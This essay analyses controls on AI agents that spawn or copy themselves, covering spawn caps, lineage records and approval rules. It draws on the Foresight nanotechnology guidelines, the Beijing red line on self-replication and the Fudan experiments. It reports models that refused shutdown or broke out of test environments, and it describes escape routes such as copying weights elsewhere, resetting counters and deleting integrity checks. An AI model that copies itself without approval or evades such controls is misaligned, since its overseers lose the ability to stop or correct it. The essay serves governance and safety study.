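# Replication permissions, spawn limits and lineage tracking for AI agents

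## What it means for an AI agent to multiply, and how it could be limited

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or calling services, towards a goal. Some agents can start other agents, and some can copy the model they run on to other machines. Computer viruses and worms have reproduced for decades, but few people wanted them to. Multiplying agents is useful because a large job gets done faster when several agents share it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "delegating tasks to other agents" in its definition of an agent, along with creating files and acting on the web.

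Multiplying agents become a problem when nobody knows how many there are or whose they are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down. These agents keep using resources and taking actions that outsiders can trace to the organisation, though no one there monitors them any more. Four controls might prevent this: requiring permission before an agent creates another, capping how many it may create, recording which agent descends from which, and capping the number of generations.

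### Helpers and copies

A coding agent has a model and a harness. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run it. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and it can refuse the model's requests. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) had one commercial coding agent list every tool its harness offered in a single session. Six of the 143 tools could start another agent.

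Our coding agent splits the repair into five parts and uses such a tool five times to start five subagents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task, usually on the same provider's servers. The provider is running a model under five more sets of instructions, and no weights have moved. The harness can close the subagents when they report back. Subagents may also be able to start subagents of their own. In the design that *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes, every subagent gets a full harness with the same tools as its parent, including the ability to spawn.

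Suppose instead that the model obtains its own weights, sends them to another server and runs them there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reserves the term self-replication for cases where an agent, without human supervision, deploys "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines, with weights, application code and runtime environment. The result is a copy, which is another running agent with the same weights, or the same weights and harness, as an existing one. If it runs on machines that neither its developer nor any authorised operator controls, it is an escaped copy. Researchers have tested in laboratories how far models can get with self-replication.

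The two cases overlap, because five helpers running on the parent's own model share its weights and are in that sense copies too. They differ from the model on the distant server in who can switch them off. "Spawn" here covers both kinds of creation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for registering agents in law, likewise uses "replicant" for both a copy and a subagent with a different function.

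Any cap on agents needs a unit to count, and the choice of unit is not obvious. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. One of these AIs uses a defence contractor's network without authorisation, and the FBI comes to the house. Whether the house contains eighteen agents or one matters for liability, because penalising the wrong agent deters nothing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews candidate units listed by the philosopher David Chalmers, including the model, the physical instance on particular hardware, and the thread. Hardware is a poor guide, since a provider may spread one conversation over several machines and run many conversations on one chip. Counting models is worse for this purpose, because the total would be one however many agents were running. A spawn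 limit has to count running agents, each with its own task and working memory, which gives eighteen in this example.

### What each control counts

A replication permission is a rule that an agent may spawn another only if an outside authority has approved, either case by case or in advance. The rule determines whether each spawn is allowed but does not track the total. Under *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, a subagent can be created only when the human at the top of the hierarchy signs its certificate, and a parent agent cannot approve a child's requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* instead calls for the decision to be written down in advance, arguing that agents replicate too fast for anyone to rule on each case.

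A spawn limit caps the number of children per agent (breadth), levels below the first agent (depth), or agents alive at once (population). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), for instance, gives a default depth cap of three layers of nesting and a default population cap of twenty subagents at a time.

A lineage record shows which agent created which, back to a root (the first agent or grant of authority, issued by a person or organisation) and to the person answerable for it. The record doesn't stop anything by itself, but when one agent misbehaves, it lets somebody find the agent's relatives. These relationships may not form a simple tree, since *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes letting owners combine components from two or more parents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) allows only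 one parent. It also treats agents with identical content as distinct, giving each new generation a fresh sequence number even when its files match an earlier generation's byte for byte.

A generation cap limits how many successive copies or modifications may separate an agent from its first ancestor. It requires a lineage record, or at least a trustworthy counter.

Many designs add attenuation, the rule that a child's permissions may be narrower than its parent's but never wider. This rule is sensible, but it does not limit the number of agents. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and has two successors. If each successor inherits the full grant, neither has more authority than the parent had, but together they can spend 200 units.

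### How fast the numbers grow

If every agent has b children and the tree runs d levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is

(b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

for any b above one. With five children each and three levels, that is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. The company asked for one.

A depth cap doesn't limit the total number of agents unless there is also a breadth cap. With a depth of three and 20 children per agent, the total is 8,421, and with 100 children per agent it is more than a million. Even at a depth of one, a single agent can keep adding children for as long as somebody pays for them.

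Limiting only breadth, the number of subagents each agent may create, also fails to limit the total. Even with one subagent per agent, the chain can go on forever. *LCM* (2026) describes an agent that hands its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, which does the same, so no agent ever does any work. The common solution is a depth check. In the pseudocode of *EffGen* (2026), the software compares the agent's depth with a maximum before creating any subagent, and an agent at the maximum has to do the job itself. Instead of a fixed maximum, *LCM* requires each level to hand on a strictly smaller task than it received, so the chain must end. *LCM* reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation. However, this rule doesn't limit the total number of agents, and a task with a thousand small parts could still use a thousand of them.

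A population cap of twenty limits how many agents can run at once, but it doesn't limit the total number created if a new agent can replace each one that finishes.

Takashita models spawning as a branching process, a mathematical model of how family lines grow or die out. Each agent makes b requests to spawn, and the harness approves each with probability p, so the average number of children is bp. The population eventually dies out if bp is one or less, but may grow without end if bp is higher. For agents that each ask for five helpers, the threshold is an approval rate of 20%, so refusing three requests out of four isn't enough to guarantee that the population dies out. In Takashita's simulations with eight requests per agent, no population reached 100,000 when the average was 0.9 children, and about 21% did when it was 1.1.

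A population that eventually dies out can still produce many agents first. If each agent creates 0.9 children on average, the expected total is ten agents per root, and that total rises steeply as the average nears one. Above that threshold, Takashita argues, a budget on the total number of activations works. A budget of 4,096 contained the population in every trial at an average of two children, but this was almost certain to happen because a population had to reach 100,000 agents to count as an escape. The model's assumption that approvals are independent, like coin tosses, is more doubtful, since a tired person clicking through prompts is unlikely to judge each one separately.

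*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) uses the same mathematics but counts only helpers that receive authority to act towards the threshold. An agent may first draft any number of candidates in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. If it drafts five and each has a one in ten chance of receiving authority, it has an average of half a child. This seems the better way to count when the concern is harmful action, but a limit meant to control computing costs would also have to include the idle candidates.

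These calculations all assume that the count is correct. If the agent keeps the count in its own notes, it can change it or start a child with the count set to zero. It could also change the count by accident when summarizing its notes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore puts the depth limit in a budget that the surrounding infrastructure sets at the start of a session and then tracks. The agent cannot negotiate this budget, and its limits can only decrease from parent to child.

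### Depth and generations

Depth and generation are easy to confuse because both count steps of descent. Depth counts the steps within one task, so it returns to zero when the repair is finished and the harness closes the helpers. Generations accumulate over the life of a lineage.

Suppose the company's coding agent writes a successor at the end of each week, with revised instructions and notes, and the successor takes over on Monday. The tree is never more than one level deep, so this would never trigger a depth cap. After a year, the running agent is 52 generations from the one somebody tested.

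If a relevant trait, such as the instruction to ask before deleting files, has probability u of changing each time an agent creates another, then a lineage is unaltered after g steps with probability (1 − u)^g. The table uses five children per agent and a u of 1%, which is an illustrative figure, not a measurement.

| Generation | Agents born | Chance that a given agent's line is unaltered | Chance of at least one alteration anywhere so far |
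|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99% | 5% |
| 2 | 25 | 98% | 26% |
| 3 | 125 | 97% | 79% |

Any one third-generation agent is very probably unaltered, but at least one alteration has probably occurred across all 155 births, and on average about four of the agents carry one. With weekly successors, the chance that the instruction is unchanged after a year is 59%. To keep that chance at 95%, a company would need a generation cap of five, after which it would start again from the tested original.

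This case concerns changes that accumulate down a line of descent, and the cap does little to limit the total number of copies. An agent with 155 direct children and no grandchildren has the same 79% risk of at least one alteration, and only a limit on the number of copies made reduces that risk.

The formula also assumes that every birth has the same independent chance u of alteration. Real alterations may share a cause, such as a corrupted note that all the helpers receive. In the extreme case, either all 155 helpers are altered or none is, so the chance of any alteration drops to 1%. There is some evidence that problems can pass from one model to another through context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) measured how far models strayed from a set goal after taking over a run that GPT-4o-mini had begun under adversarial pressure. More explicit instructions reduced the drift in certain models,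 and the effect varied by model family.

Altered agents may also reproduce at a different rate from the rest. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) models a population in which 10% of agents belong to a variant that leaves twice as many offspring as the other. The faster-reproducing variant produces an unauthorised descendant in 51% of trials, and the other does so in 1%. Both rates stay constant, but the population average rises from 6% to 10% to 16% over two generations because the faster-reproducing variant makes up a growing share of the population. These are mathematical models, and whether any deployed agents evolve in this way is an open question.

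Drift ought to be less of a worry in software than in living things, because a copy of the weights can be exact. If agents were nothing but weights, u could be zero. But prompts and memory vary, and further training changes the weights themselves. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes behaviour that shifts over long interactions with no change to the model's parameters. Memory can become less accurate when an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries, a process that *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tries to formalise. Information can also be lost when one agent briefs another. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that a subagent's failed searches can go unnoticed unless it reports them explicitly.

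Drift also happens within a single task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to a chain of delegation. If each step loses 3% of what the user intended, which is again an assumed figure, five steps lose about 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%.

This makes it hard to decide what a generation cap should count. If an exact copy with a clean memory counts as a new generation, the cap penalises the safest kind of reproduction, but if only changes to the weights count, the weekly coding agent with its revised notes never reaches the cap.

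Testing the next generation before release does not make a cap unnecessary, because a failure can take more than one inherited change to appear. Cadotte gives a small example with agents of types 0, 1 and 2, where type 2 is unauthorised and each type at first produces its own kind. One inherited change makes type 0 produce type 1, which is harmless because both are authorised. A second change makes type 1 produce type 2. A tester who checks the original rule and every rule one change away finds nothing wrong, because the failure appears only after both changes. Cadotte's remedy is to prove that no permitted sequence of changes can break the restriction. Where such a proof is possible, it would be better than a cap, but it is hard to see how anyone could produce one for agents that rewrite their own instructions in ordinary language. Stopping after a few steps is a cruder substitute.

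Human cells have a generation cap. *Cellular replication limits in the Luria-Delbrück mutation model* (Rodriguez-Brenes, Wodarz and Komarova, 2015) models a cell that starts with a fixed replication capacity. Each division produces two daughters with one unit less, and cells at zero stop dividing. This protects against cancer by limiting the size of a clone and the number of divisions, which is when mutations typically occur. Telomeres, stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes, track the count by shortening with each division. But about 90% of cancers get around the limit with telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens the telomeres again. *Critical Telomerase Activity for Uncontrolled Cell Growth* (2016) models this as turning a cell of generation i back into one of generation i − 1, and finds a critical rate above which cell numbers grow without bound.

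The cell carries its own counter, and so does an agent whose generation number is in a file it can edit. Zhu and Wang keep their registry of generations where the agent cannot modify it.

### Who can refuse

A limit on spawning needs somebody, or some piece of software, in a position to say no. There are four candidates.

The simplest place to set a spawn limit is in the agent's own instructions. A developer writes "start no more than five helpers" and relies on the agent to comply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes the risk that an agent disregards resource quotas or instructions not to proliferate.

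Limits enforced by the harness are firmer. In *L3M* (2026), an agent can create a child only by asking the harness, which looks up the parent's grant in a ledger and refuses any child that would exceed it. Spawning is a separate permission with three settings: no children, children that end when the call that started them returns, and children that may persist. These limits hold as long as the agent has to go through the harness. When Takashita removed named tools from the agent's list, the agent could still produce five of the ten kinds of effect through a shell, a general command line. It could not start another agent, but only because the shell lacked the necessary credential. A model that has copied its weights elsewhere either runs without the old harness or takes it along and can alter it.

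The host of the machine, such as a cloud company, can refuse to run a copy of an agent, whatever harness the copy uses, if the host knows what it is running. This gets difficult when there are many hosts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that once a self-sustaining population of agents is loose in open networks, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere.

*Law at the Speed of AI* relies on banks, airlines and other businesses to turn away an agent that cannot prove its registration. These businesses don't need to know where the agent runs. But refusal limits the agent only if it needs something from them, and a copy that already has its computing power may need very little.

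It also matters whether unauthorised copies are blocked before they are created or removed afterwards. Cadotte shows that removing them quickly may not be enough. Suppose an authorised population of 100 doubles every generation, each member produces an average of 0.01 unauthorised copies per generation, and monitoring limits each of those copies to an average of 0.5 successors. Although every unauthorised line is dying out, there are still about 680 unauthorised copies after ten generations, because the authorised agents keep making more.

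Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, make replication even harder to control because the person running the model chooses the harness and often owns the machine. The effectiveness of any permission, cap or record therefore depends on who or what can refuse a request (the agent, its harness, the machine's host, or the parties the agent deals with) and whether they can still refuse once the copy is elsewhere.

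## The Foresight guidelines for self-replicating nanotechnology

Rules for machines that copy themselves are older than AI agents, though the machines were hypothetical. Molecular nanotechnology is the idea of manufacturing things by placing individual molecules. K. Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, proposed doing this with tiny devices called assemblers. An assembler that could build other assemblers would multiply quickly. In Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours, if it doesn't run out of raw material. He used the term "grey goo" for replicators that escape and consume the living world.

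The guidelines that grew out of this worry aim to prevent replicators from copying themselves without something that only their makers provide, so that nobody has to find an escaped copy and refuse it permission to replicate.

### The Monterey workshop

Twelve people met in Monterey, California, from 19 to 21 February 1999 to draft rules for the technology. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, sponsored the workshop with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Participants included Drexler, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. They and others spent more than a year revising the draft. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had just published a widely read warning about self-replicating technologies, joined a session in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7 of the *Foresight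 Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology* came out in June 2000.

The drafters modeled the Foresight guidelines on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued for genetic engineering in 1976. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) recounts how scientists first paused the riskiest experiments themselves, then met at Asilomar in 1975 to write guidelines, which the NIH turned into regulations for the research it funded. Many companies that were not bound by the regulations followed them anyway. The Foresight guidelines also rely on voluntary compliance, since no regulator enforces them.

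The table pairs the provisions that bear on replication with the nearest control for AI agents. Some of the pairings are loose.

| Provision in version 3.7 | Nearest control for AI agents |
|---|---|
| No replication in an uncontrolled environment | Replication permission |
| Dependence on a broadcast signal | Replication permission |
| Dependence on an artificial "vitamin" | Replication permission and spawn limit |
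| Limits on proliferation | Spawn limit |
| Traceability and audit trails | Lineage record |
| Error-free copying | Generation cap |
| Encryption that makes a miscopied blueprint useless | Generation cap |
| Termination dates | Generation cap |
| Control signals routed through the whole device | None |

### Machines that cannot copy themselves alone

The central provision is that replicators must not be "capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". This requires a machine that is unable to copy itself in the wild, whereas a replication permission only forbids unapproved copying. Version 3.7 suggests two main ways to build such a machine.

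Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that most earlier proposals had each machine carry a complete set of plans, as living things do. In the broadcast design, they would instead keep the plans in one central computer, which sends instructions to many simple constructors. Each constructor carries out instructions as they arrive and stores none of them, so copying stops when somebody switches off the computer. Cells work roughly like this inside. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends out messenger molecules, and as many as ten million ribosomes build proteins from the instructions those molecules carry.

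Subagents on a provider's servers are in a similar position to the constructors, which need the broadcast because they lack the information it carries. The provider keeps the weights, which a subagent needs for every step, and can stop serving it at any moment. In effect, the provider continuously renews the subagent's replication permission. A copy that has its own weights, however, already has everything it needs to run. Its developer could program it to check in with a central server and shut down if it gets no answer, but this wouldn't make it dependent in the way a constructor is, because whoever controls the machine can delete the check.

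The "vitamin" design withholds a material instead of information. A vitamin is a part that the replicator cannot make and somebody has to supply. Version 3.7 calls for "absolute dependence" on an artificial fuel or vitamin that exists in no natural environment. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a replicator built from hydrocarbons might need as few as two kinds of part, acetylene and one vitamin molecule. The vitamin would work as a permission, because the supplier can refuse to provide it, and also as an unusually good spawn limit. If the supplier provides enough vitamin for 1,000 machines, there will be at most 1,000 machines, regardless of which machines built which, and the limit doesn't depend on a counter that someone could reset.

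Biology offers some evidence that this can work. Freitas and Merkle cite a strain of gut bacteria from which genetic engineers removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria die within 72 hours outside the gut, where there is no thymidine. Because they can still survive inside it, the guidelines specify a substance not found in nature.

It is hard to think of a software equivalent of a vitamin. A copied model needs electricity and general-purpose computers, which cloud companies rent out by the hour. A large model needs a lot of memory and fast chips, which narrows the choice of machines, but the same chips run other people's work too. The nearest thing to a vitamin is a credential, the password or key that a service requires before it responds. The agent in Takashita's test could not start another agent through the shell because it lacked one. But credentials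 are a poor substitute, because anyone who can read one can duplicate it, and a copy with its own weights may not need the service.

Version 3.7 also recommends routing control signals through the whole device so that no part of it works independently. AI agents are much easier to separate into working parts, because the model can run without the harness that was supposed to restrain it.

### Errors, dates and records

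Version 3.7 of the guidelines aims to limit the changes that accumulate over generations of replication. It recommends that copied information be free of errors, and it discourages evolution in replicating systems and mutation outside sealed laboratories. It does not cap the number of generations, which would serve the same purpose, but Reynolds includes such a cap in his 2003 list of safety features that regulators might require.

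The guidelines' most ingenious provision is that a device carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole thing. Living things can survive many small copying errors, and evolution depends on the survivors. But a device with one wrong symbol in its encrypted blueprint would decode it into nonsense and build nothing. Errors would still occur, but each would end its own line, so every working machine in the thousandth generation would have the same blueprint as the first, and there would be no need to count generations.

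Developers can do something similar with weights by having a program compute a short fingerprint of the file, compare it with the original's and block the model from running if the two differ. This catches accidental changes, but somebody who wants to alter the model can remove the check. Reynolds accepts the same limitation for nanomachines. He expects such built-in protections to prevent accidents and to be helpful, "though not insuperable", against abuse. A bigger difficulty for agents is that much of their drift happens in prompts and memory, which are supposed to change. If the company with the weekly coding agent locked the agent's notes as well as its weights, the agent would stop drifting but would also stop learning about the company's code.

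A termination date limits time rather than the number of generations. Drexler's imaginary replicator could pass through 86 generations in a day, so even a one-day lifespan would allow far too much copying. If children inherit their parent's date, the whole lineage ends together, but if each child gets a fresh lifespan, the lineage can continue indefinitely. Version 3.7 recommends "programming termination dates into devices" without specifying whether children inherit them.

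The provisions closest to spawn limits and lineage records are the vaguest. Designs should "specifically limit proliferation", but the guidelines give no number and don't specify whether the limit applies to children, generations or the total population. Replication systems should generate audit trails, but the guidelines don't specify who keeps them or whether they must lead back to a responsible person. A replicator that writes its own audit trail has the same weakness as an agent that keeps its own count. The drafters wrote that the guidelines would have to become more specific before any law could enforce them, and Reynolds describes them as guidelines for formulating regulations.

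### The 99.99% argument

The Foresight guidelines argue against banning self-replicating machines, despite their dangers, because a ban would have to be perfect. A ban that was 100% effective could in theory avoid the risks, but one that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it.

Suppose 10,000 laboratories could build a replicator and a ban stops all but one of them. That one laboratory matters more than it would for most products because a single released replicator can multiply, and the laboratories that obeyed the ban will have given up the work that might have taught them how to respond. The Foresight guidelines also raise the concern that excessively strict rules would drive research underground and leave the countries that obeyed them weaker.

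The 99.99% figure is an illustration, and the argument is weaker than it seems. Voluntary guidelines would surely have more than one evader in 10,000, so the same arithmetic counts against them. The argument works only if law-abiding developers, left free to work, would produce defences good enough to outweigh the extra risk. That may be right, but it is a claim about technology that didn't exist. A ban would also leave evaders with fewer suppliers and fewer trained people to hire, which the argument doesn't account for. The drafters saw reasonable arguments on both sides and endorsed no treaty.

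The Foresight guidelines proposed penalties for irresponsible development and incentives for compliance, rather than a ban. Developers would be legally liable for accidents and misuse, and could face prosecution. Those who certified that they followed the guidelines could get discounts on insurance. Governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow them would, where possible, lose access to intellectual property, technology and markets, which resembles the later proposal that businesses turn away unregistered AI agents. For enforcement, the guidelines suggested laboratory certification and random inspections, among other measures, and acknowledged that enforcement would be imperfect.

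These sanctions would work well on a company that wants customers, but much less well on groups that intend to hide, which are the groups the 99.99% argument is about. The sanctions also act on people, so once a replicator is loose, they allow lawsuits but can't stop it. Reynolds thought deliberate abuse was a more serious problem than accidents, and he expected determined offenders to get around licensing as they get around controls on explosives, by substitution, theft or bribery.

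### Later versions and reception

Version 4, which the Foresight Institute published in 2004, turned the guidelines into scorecards on which developers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. It also held that self-replicating machines are unnecessary because a factory of specialised tools can do the same manufacturing, as Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued in a paper earlier that year. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid any use of self-replication except in "approved and controlled circumstances". This exception is the closest the guidelines come to a replication permission of the kind used for AI agents. The scorecard for governments makes regulators responsible for "providing approvals when necessary", but it doesn't specify when an approval is necessary. Version 4 also called for replicators that are incapable of evolving, which was stricter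 than version 3.7's guidance to discourage evolution.

Jacobstein (2006), the draft of version 6 of the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, distinguishes autonomous replicators, which carry both the machinery and the instructions to build themselves, from replicators that depend on outside help. The draft excluded only autonomous replicators from the responsible path, which in 2004 had excluded all self-replicating components. Dependent replicators might be useful in medicine or environmental monitoring, and Jacobstein thought that layers of built-in controls could make them as safe as desired. By the same distinction, a subagent on a provider's servers is a dependent replicator and an escaped copy is an autonomous one.

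Jacobstein conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in safeguards. He suggested that defence might require an "immune system" that detects and deactivates rogue replicators, but added that attackers might turn this system against itself, as in autoimmune disease.

The 2006 guidelines kept the 99.99% argument but softened "would" to "could" and added two historical examples. Jacobstein wrote that the biological weapons treaty had been violated on a massive scale from the beginning, while efforts to restrict nuclear weapons had partly succeeded. He attributed the difference to raw materials. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is scarce and so acts as a "vitamin", an essential input that must be supplied from outside. Nanomachines would need carbon, which is everywhere. Software is much more like nanomachines in this respect,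 because what it needs to be copied is widely available.

Freitas and Merkle report that Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, became the guidelines' first corporate supporter in June 2000, though it employed both of them and both had worked on the text. In 2003 the guidelines influenced the wording of a bill in the US House of Representatives that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and encryption. The final law limited the study to whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Jacobstein acknowledged that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to win industry acceptance.

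Freitas and Merkle quote the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", although he had warned in a 1972 lecture that self-reproducing machines, used unwisely, could lead rapidly to ecological disaster. He thought people could relax the guidelines later as they gained experience, as they had with the rules for recombinant DNA.

Biologists could relax their rules because they had done the experiments and the feared epidemics hadn't appeared. But Reynolds wrote in 2003 that molecular nanotechnology "barely exists", and nobody has since built the self-replicating machines that the Foresight guidelines were meant to govern. The guidelines were never tested, so nobody can tell whether they were too cautious or would have failed at the first serious attempt to evade them.

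## The proposed rule that no AI may copy itself without human approval

The nanotechnology guidelines called for machines that could not copy themselves in the wild. In March 2024, a group of scientists proposed a similar rule for AI in Beijing, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together researchers from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a short list of "red lines" for AI development. The first is that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

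The statement is not binding, and its influence comes from the people behind it. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those who called for the red lines. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Others at the meeting included the founding and current chairmen of the Beijing Academy of AI and two governance specialists, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, and the organisers say the officials were enthusiastic.

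### What counts as a copy

The Beijing statement doesn't define "AI system", so it is unclear whether the rule covers subagents. A coding agent that starts five subagents on its own model has created five more systems if the term means a running agent, but has copied nothing if it means the weights.

| What the agent does | If "system" means the weights | If "system" means a running agent |
|---|---|---|
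| Starts five subagents on its own model | Not covered | Covered |
| Starts 500 subagents on a much weaker model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Stores its weights on another server without running them | Covered | Not covered |
| Runs its weights on another server | Covered | Covered |
| Trains and runs a new model as able as itself | Covered | Covered |

Extending the rule to new systems closes a loophole, since an AI could otherwise train a successor with different weights and claim that it had copied nothing. But the rule then depends on comparing the new system's abilities with its parent's. Five helpers as capable as the parent may need approval when 500 weaker ones do not, although the 500 could do more damage together. A weaker model with better tools might also be as capable as its parent.

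### What counts as approval

"Explicit" rules out approval that is only inferred. A user who asks for a software repair, and never learns that five subagents carried it out, has approved the repair but not the subagents. Ticking a box marked "allow subagents" is explicit approval, even though the user gives it in advance and without knowing how many there will be. Approval can be explicit without being specific, so standing approval seems to be enough under the word's ordinary meaning.

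The difficulty with this rule is that one approval can cover many agents. If an approved agent may start five helpers, and each helper may start five more, down to three levels, that approval authorises 155 helpers. The payment protocol *AESP* avoids this by requiring a human to sign for every subagent, which is safer but adds a lot of work for the human.

The wording also doesn't specify which human must approve. A criminal who tells an agent to spread to other people's computers has given explicit human approval. To prohibit this, the rule would have to name who may approve, such as the developer, a regulator or the owner of the machine that will run the copy.

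Read literally, the words "and assistance" mean that a person must contribute something to the copying, much as the nanotechnology guidelines called for somebody to supply a vitamin. Standing approval would then not be enough, because nobody helps when software starts subagents automatically. The rule would outlaw this common feature of coding agents even if their users had agreed to it, which the drafters may not have intended.

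### Ability or act

The words "be able to" could mean that the rule bans the ability to self-copy, or only the act. The organisers take the first view, describing the statement as advocating a ban on developing systems that can autonomously replicate. The rest of the list supports this reading. The red line on power-seeking forbids an AI to "take actions" that unduly increase its power, while the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception all concern what a system is able to do. Since the drafters used both forms on one page, the difference is probably deliberate.

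A model's ability to copy itself depends on its harness. The same model may be able to do it with a command line and the right credentials, but not with neither. If "AI system" includes the harness, a developer could comply by restricting the model's access, without making the model any less capable. If it means the model alone, the developer would have to produce a model that could not copy itself even with every tool it needed. That would be much harder, because copying a large file and starting a program are ordinary computer skills.

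IDAIS also put the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Acceptable evidence includes rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. Testing can show that a locked-in system failed to copy itself under the conditions tested, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model could do in another harness.

### The Fudan test

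In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight AI models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had already crossed the proposed limit on self-replication. The researchers put each model in a harness that let it run commands and told it to replicate itself. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine of ten.

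With so few trials, the rates of 50% and 90% are rough. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 19% to 81% for the first model and from about 55% to nearly 100% for the second. The test shows that both models could copy themselves, but the intervals overlap too much to show that one was better at it.

Critics objected that the models copied themselves because researchers told them to, which does not show that they would try to escape. The models also had no security to get past, since their weights were already public. Whether they crossed the Beijing line depends on the ambiguities above. If the rule forbids acts, the researchers' instruction looks like explicit approval, so the models did not break the rule. If it forbids an ability, the instruction is irrelevant, because a model that can copy itself on request could presumably do so without being asked. The Fudan researchers' announcement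 depends on the second reading, which is also the more natural reading of the text.

The objection does show that the ability reading sets a low threshold. Starting a second copy on a machine that already holds the weights is much easier than surviving on the internet, where a model must obtain computing power and avoid being shut down. Later experiments have tested newer models under harder conditions.

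### The rule in later texts

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the most prominent campaign to take up the idea of red lines. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue and Hadfield. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but it leaves the choice of lines to them and doesn't itself endorse a rule on copying.

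The campaign mentions replication only in its answers to frequently asked questions, where one of several examples would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers attribute this example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it differs from the Beijing wording. It makes clear that the rule covers systems able to replicate, whether or not they do so, and it drops the requirement for human assistance. The organisers also summarise the Beijing rule as restricting systems that replicate "without human oversight", which is weaker still because a person can oversee a process without approving each step. They add that the campaign endorses no specific red line. The same page cites a forecast, with a median date of 2027, for when AI will be able to replicate and spread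 across the internet, which is a different threshold from the one the Fudan researchers tested.

China's main texts on AI treat self-replication as a risk but don't prohibit it. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework lists "conducting self-replication" among the things AI might do in future, along with acquiring outside resources and attempting to seize control from humans. It classes self-replication as an ethical risk and offers two technical measures for such risks, neither of which involves approving copies. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and the other is to equip AI in important sectors with emergency controls.

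The first version also proposed registering AI systems above a certain capacity and giving those that serve the public a digital certificate. These measures would help establish who runs a known service. But an escaped copy has no reason to register, and a certificate for the service wouldn't by itself tell its subagents apart.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it a standards roadmap that reveals growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the new version describes a sudden leap in intelligence, after which an AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. It also added preventing loss of control to its principles.

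TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, describes some of these risks as already present. Its preface warns that AI already shows a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, which the Beijing rule covers along with self-copying. Its list of model risks includes models that acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, which an agent would usually have to do before running a copy elsewhere. The framework also cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down or broke out of a test environment.

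An appendix on managing agents comes closer to a replication permission. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, it says each agent should have a unique identity and the fewest permissions it can work with, and a human should approve high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, its operator should revoke its credentials and stop any processes still running. If starting another agent counted as a high-risk operation, the approval rule would work as a replication permission for subagents. It depends on an operator who controls the agent, so it could do little about an escaped copy.

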